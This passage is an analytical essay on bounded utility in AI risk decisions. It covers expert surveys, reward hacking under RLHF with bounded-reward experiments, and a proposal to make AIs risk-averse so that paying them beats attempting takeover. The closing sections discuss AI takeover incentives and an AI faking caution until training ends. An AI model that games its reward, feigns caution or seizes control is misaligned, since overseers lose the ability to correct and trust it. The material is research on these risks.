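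If the gamble's bad outcome is extinction instead, both bounded views allow a risk of up to 20%, and the unbounded view allows 99.99%. As MacAskill (2025) explains in *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the essay, the two bounded views imply the same choice in every gamble where nothing is worse than extinction. Someone whose only fear about AI is extinction therefore doesn't need to know whether utility has a lower bound, or where it is.

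### A cautious plan and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare two options, each with several possible results. They don't tie the options to AI, but the first could represent slow, careful development and the second a race to build the most powerful systems.

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
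| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

A eutopia is a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. To calculate expected values, we can treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. The second assumption matters a lot because, if utility is bounded above but not below, a milder dystopia would make the upside-focused option look much better.

With both bounds, the safety-focused option is worth

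0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77,

and the upside-focused option is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. With only an upper bound, the safety-focused option is again worth 0.77, but the upside-focused option is worth 0.7 − 1,000 = −999.3. On the unbounded view, the safety-focused option is worth only about 0.05 and the upside-focused option 0.6.

Both bounded views therefore favor safety, although by very different margins. The upper bound decides this choice by making the common-sense utopia nearly as good as any other available outcome. The floor isn't decisive, because even if we replaced the dystopia with extinction, the upside-focused option would be worth 0.7, still less than 0.77.

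With different probabilities, the lower bound can easily change the decision. Suppose the upside-focused option has an 85% chance of eutopia, a 14% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of dystopia. With both bounds it is worth 0.84, more than the other option's 0.77. With only an upper bound it is worth about −99.

### Putting the views on one scale

Many people will find each of these views somewhat plausible. Suppose someone gives each a probability of one third and wants to choose by the average of the three values. Each view's numbers can be rescaled without changing how it ranks choices. Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view therefore assumes that the difference between those two outcomes matters equally on all three. We could just as well assume that some other difference matters equally.

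The table below gives the value of the upside-focused option minus the value of the safety-focused option under four such assumptions. A positive number means the upside-focused option has the higher value. Each row has its own unit, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Difference on which the views agree | Unbounded | Bounded both ways | Bounded only above | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
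| Extinction to best | 0.55 | −0.17 | −1,000 | −333 |
| Worst to best | 0.27 | −0.085 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.55 | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Pairwise | 5,499 | −0.17 | −1,000 | 1,500 |

The pairwise method compares the views two at a time. Suffering counts in full on both the unbounded view and the view with only an upper bound, so it seems natural to give the worst future the same value, −10,000, on both. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view. Good futures have the same value on the two bounded views, so the best future is worth 1 on each.

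The safety-focused option wins overwhelmingly in the first row and loses overwhelmingly in the last, although the three views and their probabilities are the same in both. On the first scale, the safety-focused option wins if the view with only an upper bound has a probability of at least about 1 in 5,000 and the other two views split the rest equally. On the pairwise scale, that view would need a probability of about 73%.

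Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three scales because they depend on the size of the reachable universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that it is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On the unbounded view, this makes the best feasible future more than a billion times better. If we still assign that future a value of 1, saving a given number of lives counts for less than a billionth as much as before. It seems absurd for such a discovery to make the unbounded view almost irrelevant to everyday choices.

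They view variance normalization, a statistical method, more favorably. It takes a fixed probability distribution over outcomes and scales each view's values so that the difference between the average outcome and one a standard deviation better is the same for every view. This is meant to keep any view from having higher stakes than another in general. With numbers they consider reasonable, the safety-focused option comes out only slightly ahead of the other.

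Under both variance normalization and the pairwise method, the stakes between extinction and the best future are highest on the unbounded view. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this view should therefore carry the most weight when every option is better than extinction. A note in MacAskill's collection gives a possible reply. If we didn't yet know what the world was like, the unbounded view would imply that most of its influence should be in worlds where far more value is possible than in ours, so it might have very little influence in our world.

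The case for a cautious AI policy based on a small chance of unlimited losses relies on a particular way of comparing views, and the most obvious way is one of the hardest to defend. None of this shows that a cautious policy is wrong.

### When the floor matters

Suppose a delay would lower the chance that AI causes extinction from 10% to 5%, but would also reduce the value of the future by some share c if humanity survives. If surviving without the delay is worth V, the delay is worthwhile when

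0.95 × (1 − c) × V > 0.9 × V,

which means that c is below about 5.3%. V cancels out, and nothing worse than extinction appears in the calculation. The three views may disagree about how large c is, but a floor makes no difference. The same is true of most choices in which there is a sizeable chance of losing nearly everything and little chance of anything worse.

Adding a 1 in 100,000 chance of the worst feasible future lowers expected value by about 0.00002 if utility has both bounds and the alternative was the best future. If utility has only an upper bound, the same chance lowers expected value by 0.1, as much as a 10% chance of extinction would. Someone with the second view should therefore care as much about a tiny risk of vast suffering as about a substantial risk that everyone dies.

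In an example like this, though, a utility function with only an upper bound leads to the same decisions as one with a floor at −10,000, because no feasible future is worse than that. The decisions depend on how bad the worst feasible future is compared with the best, so a very low floor offers little protection. Having no floor matters only if we can't say what the physical limits are, because ever worse futures may then keep adding to the expected loss.

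A floor on utility also changes decisions when things are already very bad. Suppose a misaligned system has caused 49 units of suffering, and we could release a second, untested system to stop it. There is a 5% chance that this ends the suffering and a 95% chance that it multiplies it by a hundred. If x units of suffering have utility −x/(1 + x), doing nothing has a utility of −0.98 and releasing the second system has an expected utility of about −0.95, so we should release it. If x units have utility −x, the values are −49 and −4,655, so we should not. One of the main arguments against a floor this high is that it gives desperate people a reason to risk making things much worse.

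### What experts have estimated

How often these cases arise depends on the probabilities, which for advanced AI nobody can calculate from past frequencies. The best available substitute is to ask experts.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports on the group's fourth survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. In the main question, the group asked for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This English wording is from the previous survey, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After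 a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023.

The answers vary widely. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents to what appears to be the same survey gave 1% or less, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

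Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters about the risk of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and at 2% if it is slow. With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. The panel also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

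A risk estimate can sound just as alarming when it uses a lower threshold for catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI over the next five years at 10%, unless there are more safeguards. Catastrophic harm here includes any event that costs over $100 billion, even if nobody dies.

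It also matters who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people at a Harvard event on the subject, who were asked a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. The question had an extra qualification and the audience had chosen to attend, so the result is weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of leading to extinction or worse and otherwise brings about the best feasible future, and that the alternative is a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If extinction is the worst that can happen, the gamble is worth 0.9 on both bounded views, so it beats the utopia. With both bounds, the gamble's value falls to the utopia's only if all of those catastrophes are the worst feasible future, but with only an upper bound, one in 10,000 is enough. At a 25% chance of extinction,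 the gamble is worth at most 0.75 on either view, so the quarter of researchers with estimates that high should refuse it whether or not they think value has a lower bound. These figures overstate the gamble's value, because surviving the arrival of advanced AI doesn't guarantee the best feasible future.

The surveys don't show how likely the worst futures are. In an older question, AI Impacts asked researchers to divide their probability among five groups of outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, reports that the median respondent in 2022 gave it 5%. AI Impacts notes in its *FAQ* that this question and those about extinction or disempowerment got similar answers in 2023, and takes this as a sign that the result is robust. That seems right, but none of these questions separates extinction from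 outcomes that are far worse. If utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, that distinction could matter more than the difference between a 1% and a 25% chance of extinction.

Researchers don't draw a single policy from the estimates either. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, though 72% wanted more work on AI safety. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

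### Whether the case for AI risk needs an unbounded loss

Yudkowsky argues in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile" that if the goals that shape the future leave out even one important human value, the future could contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but not boredom, and so repeats one perfected experience until the end of time. A future worth almost nothing has a value near 0 on all three of Moorhouse and MacAskill's views, about the same as extinction, and the loss would be immense but finite.

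Moorhouse and MacAskill give a simple model of how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. If there are five factors and all of them are 0.9, the product is 0.59. If one of them falls to 0.01, the product is 0.0066, so 99% of the value is lost even though the average of the five factors is still 0.72. Value in this model is always between 0 and 1, so the conclusion that an incomplete objective can destroy nearly everything does not depend on Theorem 2.

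In her 2022 essay "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, disputes the claim that small flaws do so much harm. She argues that people's values already differ, and that it isn't obvious the future would be worthless if someone with slightly different values shaped it. She also points out that AI systems learn to generate realistic faces without leaving out the nose, although nobody gives them a complete list of what a face contains. Perhaps they could learn human values the same way.

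The example of faces is a good reason to doubt that a learned objective will leave out something as obvious as food. It is weaker evidence about strong optimization, because generating typical faces is quite different from searching for the image with the highest possible score for being a face. That image might look like nothing we would recognize. Cross and colleagues showed that an objective can be almost entirely accurate and still give its highest score to the worst state, though they didn't show that training is likely to produce such an objective.

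Grace and Yudkowsky disagree about how accurate an AI system's objective will be, and about whether gains in some things people care about can make up for losses in others. If Grace is right about both, optimizing an imperfect objective does little harm, even if utility has no floor. Yudkowsky's view implies that it destroys almost everything of value even if there is a floor, so neither side has to take a position on whether one exists.

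An upper bound on utility may matter more here. Suppose an AI system preserves a common-sense utopia in our solar system and uses the rest of the reachable universe for something worthless. This outcome loses 20% of the value of the best feasible future on either bounded view, and 99.99% on the unbounded view.

MacAskill's own estimates show what follows for priorities. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that if it does, the future will probably be less than 10% as good as it could be. Taking 80% and 10% as the numbers, eliminating the risk to survival would gain

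0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which is 36 times as much. If surviving futures were instead as good as the common-sense utopia is on the bounded views, with a value of 0.8, each would gain 16%. MacAskill isn't confident that improving surviving futures should take priority even on his own numbers, because it may be harder to make progress on.

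### Choosing by the worst case alone

All of these calculations weigh outcomes by their probabilities. One might object that the probabilities are too uncertain for this, and that we should instead choose the option with the best worst case, which decision theorists call the maxmin rule.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the maxmin rule in a version of their model where the person can give the machine a new proxy at regular intervals or switch it off. Switching it off leaves the world as it is, so the gain in utility is zero. They state in Proposition 3 that a person following this rule should switch the machine off immediately.

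The proof considers the worst a machine could do while still improving its proxy. It could raise, at a small rate ε, an attribute that the proxy counts, and lower, at a rate of 1/ε, one that the proxy ignores. The proxy improves, as the model requires, but if ε is small enough, true utility falls however briefly the machine runs. So the worst case from running the machine is always worse than switching it off.

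A floor on utility makes no difference to this. In the earlier two-attribute example, the world starts at (0, 0). If ε is 0.01, then after 0.01 units of time the first attribute has risen by 0.0001 and the second has fallen by 1. Utility drops from −2 to about −3.72 without a floor, and from about −0.667 to −0.788 with a floor of −1. The maxmin rule depends only on which outcomes are worse, so changing the size of the loss can't change which option it selects. The proof requires the neglected attribute to be above its minimum, because otherwise the machine couldn't reduce it.

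Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and then assume that the machine doesn't waste resources. In their content-recommendation example, the worst case is a system that destroys the diversity of content without earning any extra revenue. The rule treats this possibility as decisive however unlikely it is, and would count just as strongly against a machine that might do slight harm as against one that might kill everyone.

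The maxmin rule also gives such a clear result only because the model treats switching the machine off as perfectly safe. In reality, a world without advanced AI could still suffer an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. If the worst outcome is possible whether or not we run the machine, both choices have the same worst case and the rule ranks them equally, even if the chance of that outcome is one in ten with the machine and one in a million without it.

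## Putting a bound on the machine's objective instead

People can choose a machine's objective as well as whether to run it, and one natural suggestion is to make the objective bounded. This is easy to confuse with the claim that true utility is bounded. A designer writes or trains the objective, but can't decide whether true utility has a floor. Either can be bounded without the other, so a bound on the objective doesn't limit how far true utility can fall.

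### Squeezing or capping the objective

In the two-attribute example, a machine that maximized s1 took the world to (5, −5) when s2 could fall to −5, and true utility ended at about −148. Replacing the objective with the bounded function tanh(s1) leads to the same outcome, because tanh(s1) rises whenever s1 does and so is still highest at s1 = 5. Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also applies to bounded proxies like this one.

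The squeeze does leave the machine with almost nothing to gain from the last steps. Raising s1 from 3 to 5 increases tanh(s1) by only 0.005, so even a small penalty can outweigh it. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.01 for each unit of s1, as a crude penalty for changing the world. A machine with the objective s1 − 0.01·s1 still goes to 5, but one with the objective tanh(s1) − 0.01·s1 stops at about 3, where true utility is about −20. Raising the penalty to 0.1 stops it at about 1.8, where true utility is about −6.3. The penalty would have to exceed 1 per unit to stop the machine with the unbounded objective.

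A flat cap is a bigger change, because the objective is no longer strictly increasing and Theorem 2 doesn't apply. Suppose the objective stops increasing once s1 reaches 1. The machine then has no incentive to use up more of s2, so it can stop at (1, −1), where true utility is about −3.1. But it also has no incentive to preserve s2, so it has no reason to prefer that state to (5, −5), where true utility is lower, or to (1, −5), where it is slightly lower still.

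Even stopping at (1, −1) is worse than staying at the start, where true utility was −2. With a cap at 0, the machine would have left the world unchanged. To set the cap correctly, the designer needs to know when more s1 stops being worth the loss of s2, and a designer who knew that could probably have written a better objective.

### What changes when the machine is uncertain

Uncertainty can restore the incentive that a flat cap removes. Suppose some of what the machine takes from s2 is lost before it reaches s1, and the loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 units. If the machine takes 3 units, s1 has a 50% chance of reaching the cap of 1. Taking 4 raises the chance to 75%, and only taking all 5 makes it certain. The capped machine therefore takes all 5, and true utility again ends near −148.

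A capped objective rewards every increase in the probability of reaching the cap. As long as any doubt remains, a machine that has almost certainly reached the cap can still gain by building a reserve or checking its measurements again. Both use resources that people might want for something else.

A cap makes long shots much less attractive. Suppose the machine can have s1 = 1 for certain, or a 1% chance of s1 = 200 and otherwise 0. Without a cap, the gamble has an expected value of 2, so the machine takes it. With s1 capped at 1, the gamble is worth 0.01 and the sure option is worth 1. Under tanh(s1), the gamble is still worth 0.01 and the sure option is worth 0.76. Either bound would also protect the machine from a Pascal's mugger who promises enormous gains.

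This protection depends on the machine having a good alternative to the gamble. If the alternative is s1 = 0, a 1% chance of reaching the cap is better than none, so the capped machine gambles too.

### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

Gambles matter for language models because a model gives different answers with different probabilities, and training usually maximizes its average reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward is an imperfect proxy, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measure the change with KL divergence, which is small when both models give answers with nearly the same probabilities.

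Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. A model can then get an enormous average reward by occasionally giving an answer with an even larger error.

Suppose the original model's chance of getting a reward above t is 1/t³, and a new model raises that chance to 10/t but otherwise behaves as before. The average reward rises by about 10 or more, whatever t is. At t = 1,000, the chance goes from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is about 0.0003. The same argument works with any number in place of 10, so the average reward can be arbitrarily high while the KL penalty is arbitrarily small. If the original chance were e^(−t) instead, which is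 not heavy-tailed, raising it to 10/t would give a KL divergence of about 10 however large t was.

If true utility has light tails, a model with a tiny KL divergence from the original can't be much better than it, so true utility gains essentially nothing while the proxy reward grows without limit. The loss is finite because people miss out on whatever benefit training would have brought, but the model ends up about as useful as it was before. If instead the errors have light tails and are independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes true utility as high as we like.

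Settling for a good enough answer doesn't necessarily help. Kwa and colleagues also consider a machine that picks at random among answers with a reward above some threshold. If the errors have much heavier tails than true utility, an answer that passes a very high threshold almost certainly passed because of an error. As the threshold rises, the expected true utility of the chosen answer falls back to the average for all answers.

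Kwa and colleagues' tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. They examined the scores of tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing, 1% of the time, the highest-scoring text they found would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But other researchers had found that optimizing small reward models too hard lowers true utility. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors and true utility are not independent, so heavy tails are probably not the main explanation for the failures people had seen by 2024.

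A bounded reward rules out this particular failure, but only if the bound applies to each answer. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1,000 for 1% of its answers and 0 for the rest, for an average of 10. If we apply the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1, to that average, we get 0.99995, so the rare errors still give the model nearly the maximum reward. If we apply the function to each reward first and then average, we get 0.505, barely above the 0.5 the model would get without the errors.

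Bounding the reward can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose actual profits have heavy tails. If its designers clip its rewards, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Training language models on a bounded reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of changing the reward. In reward hacking, the model exploits flaws in the reward model, so its score rises while its answers get worse. Their own method, PAR, subtracts a reference answer's score from that of the model's answer and applies the sigmoid function to the difference. The result can be read as the probability that the reward model prefers the model's answer over the reference.

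The main comparison used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the trained model's answers against those of the starting model. The table gives the win rates of some of the methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test, adjusted for length. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

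| Method | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reward | None | 0.1% |
| Clip: keep the reward within one standard deviation of its running average | Above and below, but they move | 0.0% |
| LSC: logarithm of a sigmoid | Above only | 47.6% |
| WARM: average the weights of five reward models | None | 60.7% |
| Minmax: rescale between the lowest and highest rewards so far | Above and below | 67.0% |
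| PAR: sigmoid | Above and below | 70.8% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded, rising quickly at first and then leveling off. In separate runs, lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking. But Clip bounds the reward and still fails completely, while WARM does well without a bound. A sigmoid that starts flat and then rises abruptly led to reward hacking later in training, so the shape of the reward seems to matter as well as its bounds.

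A sigmoid doesn't change which answer to a given question scores highest. The KL penalty, which Fu and colleagues kept, probably explains part of why it still helps. As in the tanh example with a small penalty, a reward that levels off gives the model less incentive to keep moving away from the original model. The sigmoid also prevents a few huge scores from dominating the average.

Fu and colleagues emphasize a different reason. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unreliable, which destabilizes training. Consistent with this, they found that bounding rewards helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. They also prove that when every reward has an absolute value below 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They used γ = 0.999 for PPO, which makes this limit a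 million, so their experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

The benefit also varied between models. With the unchanged reward, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B's collapsed too, while PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse with either reward. PAR did little to improve the best version of a model from training. Its main advantage was keeping the model good for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

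All of these experiments used ordinary conversations, and other language models did most of the judging. As a check, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers. One preferred the PAR-trained model's answers 70% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the automated judge's 68.5%. The experiments are good evidence that a bounded reward can make training more stable, but weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do with an incomplete objective.

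### Making AI systems averse to risk

A more ambitious proposal uses a bound to make AI systems unwilling to gamble on taking over. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have, whatever their other goals are. If an AI then turns out to have the wrong goals, people could pay it to cooperate.

The suggested utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

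where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. It never exceeds 1. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI's attitude to winning or losing a given number of dollars is the same however rich it is.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability q and otherwise leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects people to pay it x dollars with probability p. Even if success would bring the whole universe, rebelling is worth at most q, so the AI cooperates if p × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than q, which means that

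x > 100 × ln(p / (p − q)).

With p = 51% and q = 50%, an offer of $394 is enough. With p = 90%, about $81 is enough. If the AI valued resources in proportion to their amount, an offer it trusted at 51% would have to include about 98% of the universe. The upper bound is essential here because the AI would be reckless without one.

The AI doesn't need to be this cautious. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, it would be almost neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and the necessary offer would be about $3.94 million. More caution can make the AI more likely to steal, because an extremely risk-averse AI would value both $10 and $394 at nearly the maximum. It would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

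### Objections to risk-averse AI

The formula has no solution when q is at least as large as p, so no payment can deter an AI that is at least as confident of taking over as of being paid. Like tanh(s1), this utility function doesn't change the ranking of outcomes that are certain, and takeover might be almost certain to succeed for a powerful enough AI. Forethought replies that less powerful AIs will come first and will have reason to suspect that any opportunity to rebel is a test. People could pay them to reveal bad goals and to help make later systems safe.

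A second problem is that the utility function has no lower bound. Utility stays between 0 and 1 if w can't fall below zero, but an AI may care about things for which w can fall far below zero. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, so that w is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. A world with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would give up a guaranteed supply of blue paperclips, however large, to avoid a one in 100 million chance of that world. This negative recklessness has the same disturbing implication as before. Forethought warns that an AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent tiny risks of something worse, and advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with such a goal.

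Forethought argues that payment can usually stop such an AI from taking over to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that a successful rebellion would prevent, and the AI could use $394 to offset part of the damage. Because utility falls so steeply, this would remove about 98% of the disutility, so a 51% chance of payment is slightly better for the AI than a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe completely. But this depends on the AI being able to spend its pay when the catastrophe happens. If obeying an instruction would multiply a tiny risk by 1,000, the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it could spend the money then.

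Payment may also create bad incentives. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Risk Averse AIs*, a reader objects that employers don't reward workers for reporting their own disloyalty, because some would become disloyal to collect the reward. The reply is that the AI would get the money first and reveal its goals by how it spent the money. On LessWrong, one reply in *Risk Averse AIs* is that a failed takeover by a less cautious AI might not be a useful warning, because people might dismiss the attempt as a strange accident or the news might never leave the company.

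Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether the training would work. Developers can train an AI on small gambles, such as a choice between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10, but they need its caution to carry over to a chance of controlling the world. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also pretend to be cautious until training was over. Forethought hopes that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it is capable of pretending, and cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

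Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested the first part of this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small language model, avoid risk when the stakes were low, then offered it gambles with astronomically high stakes. According to Forethought, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. This is encouraging, but researchers can't directly test the choice that matters most, because they can't safely offer a model a real opportunity to take over.
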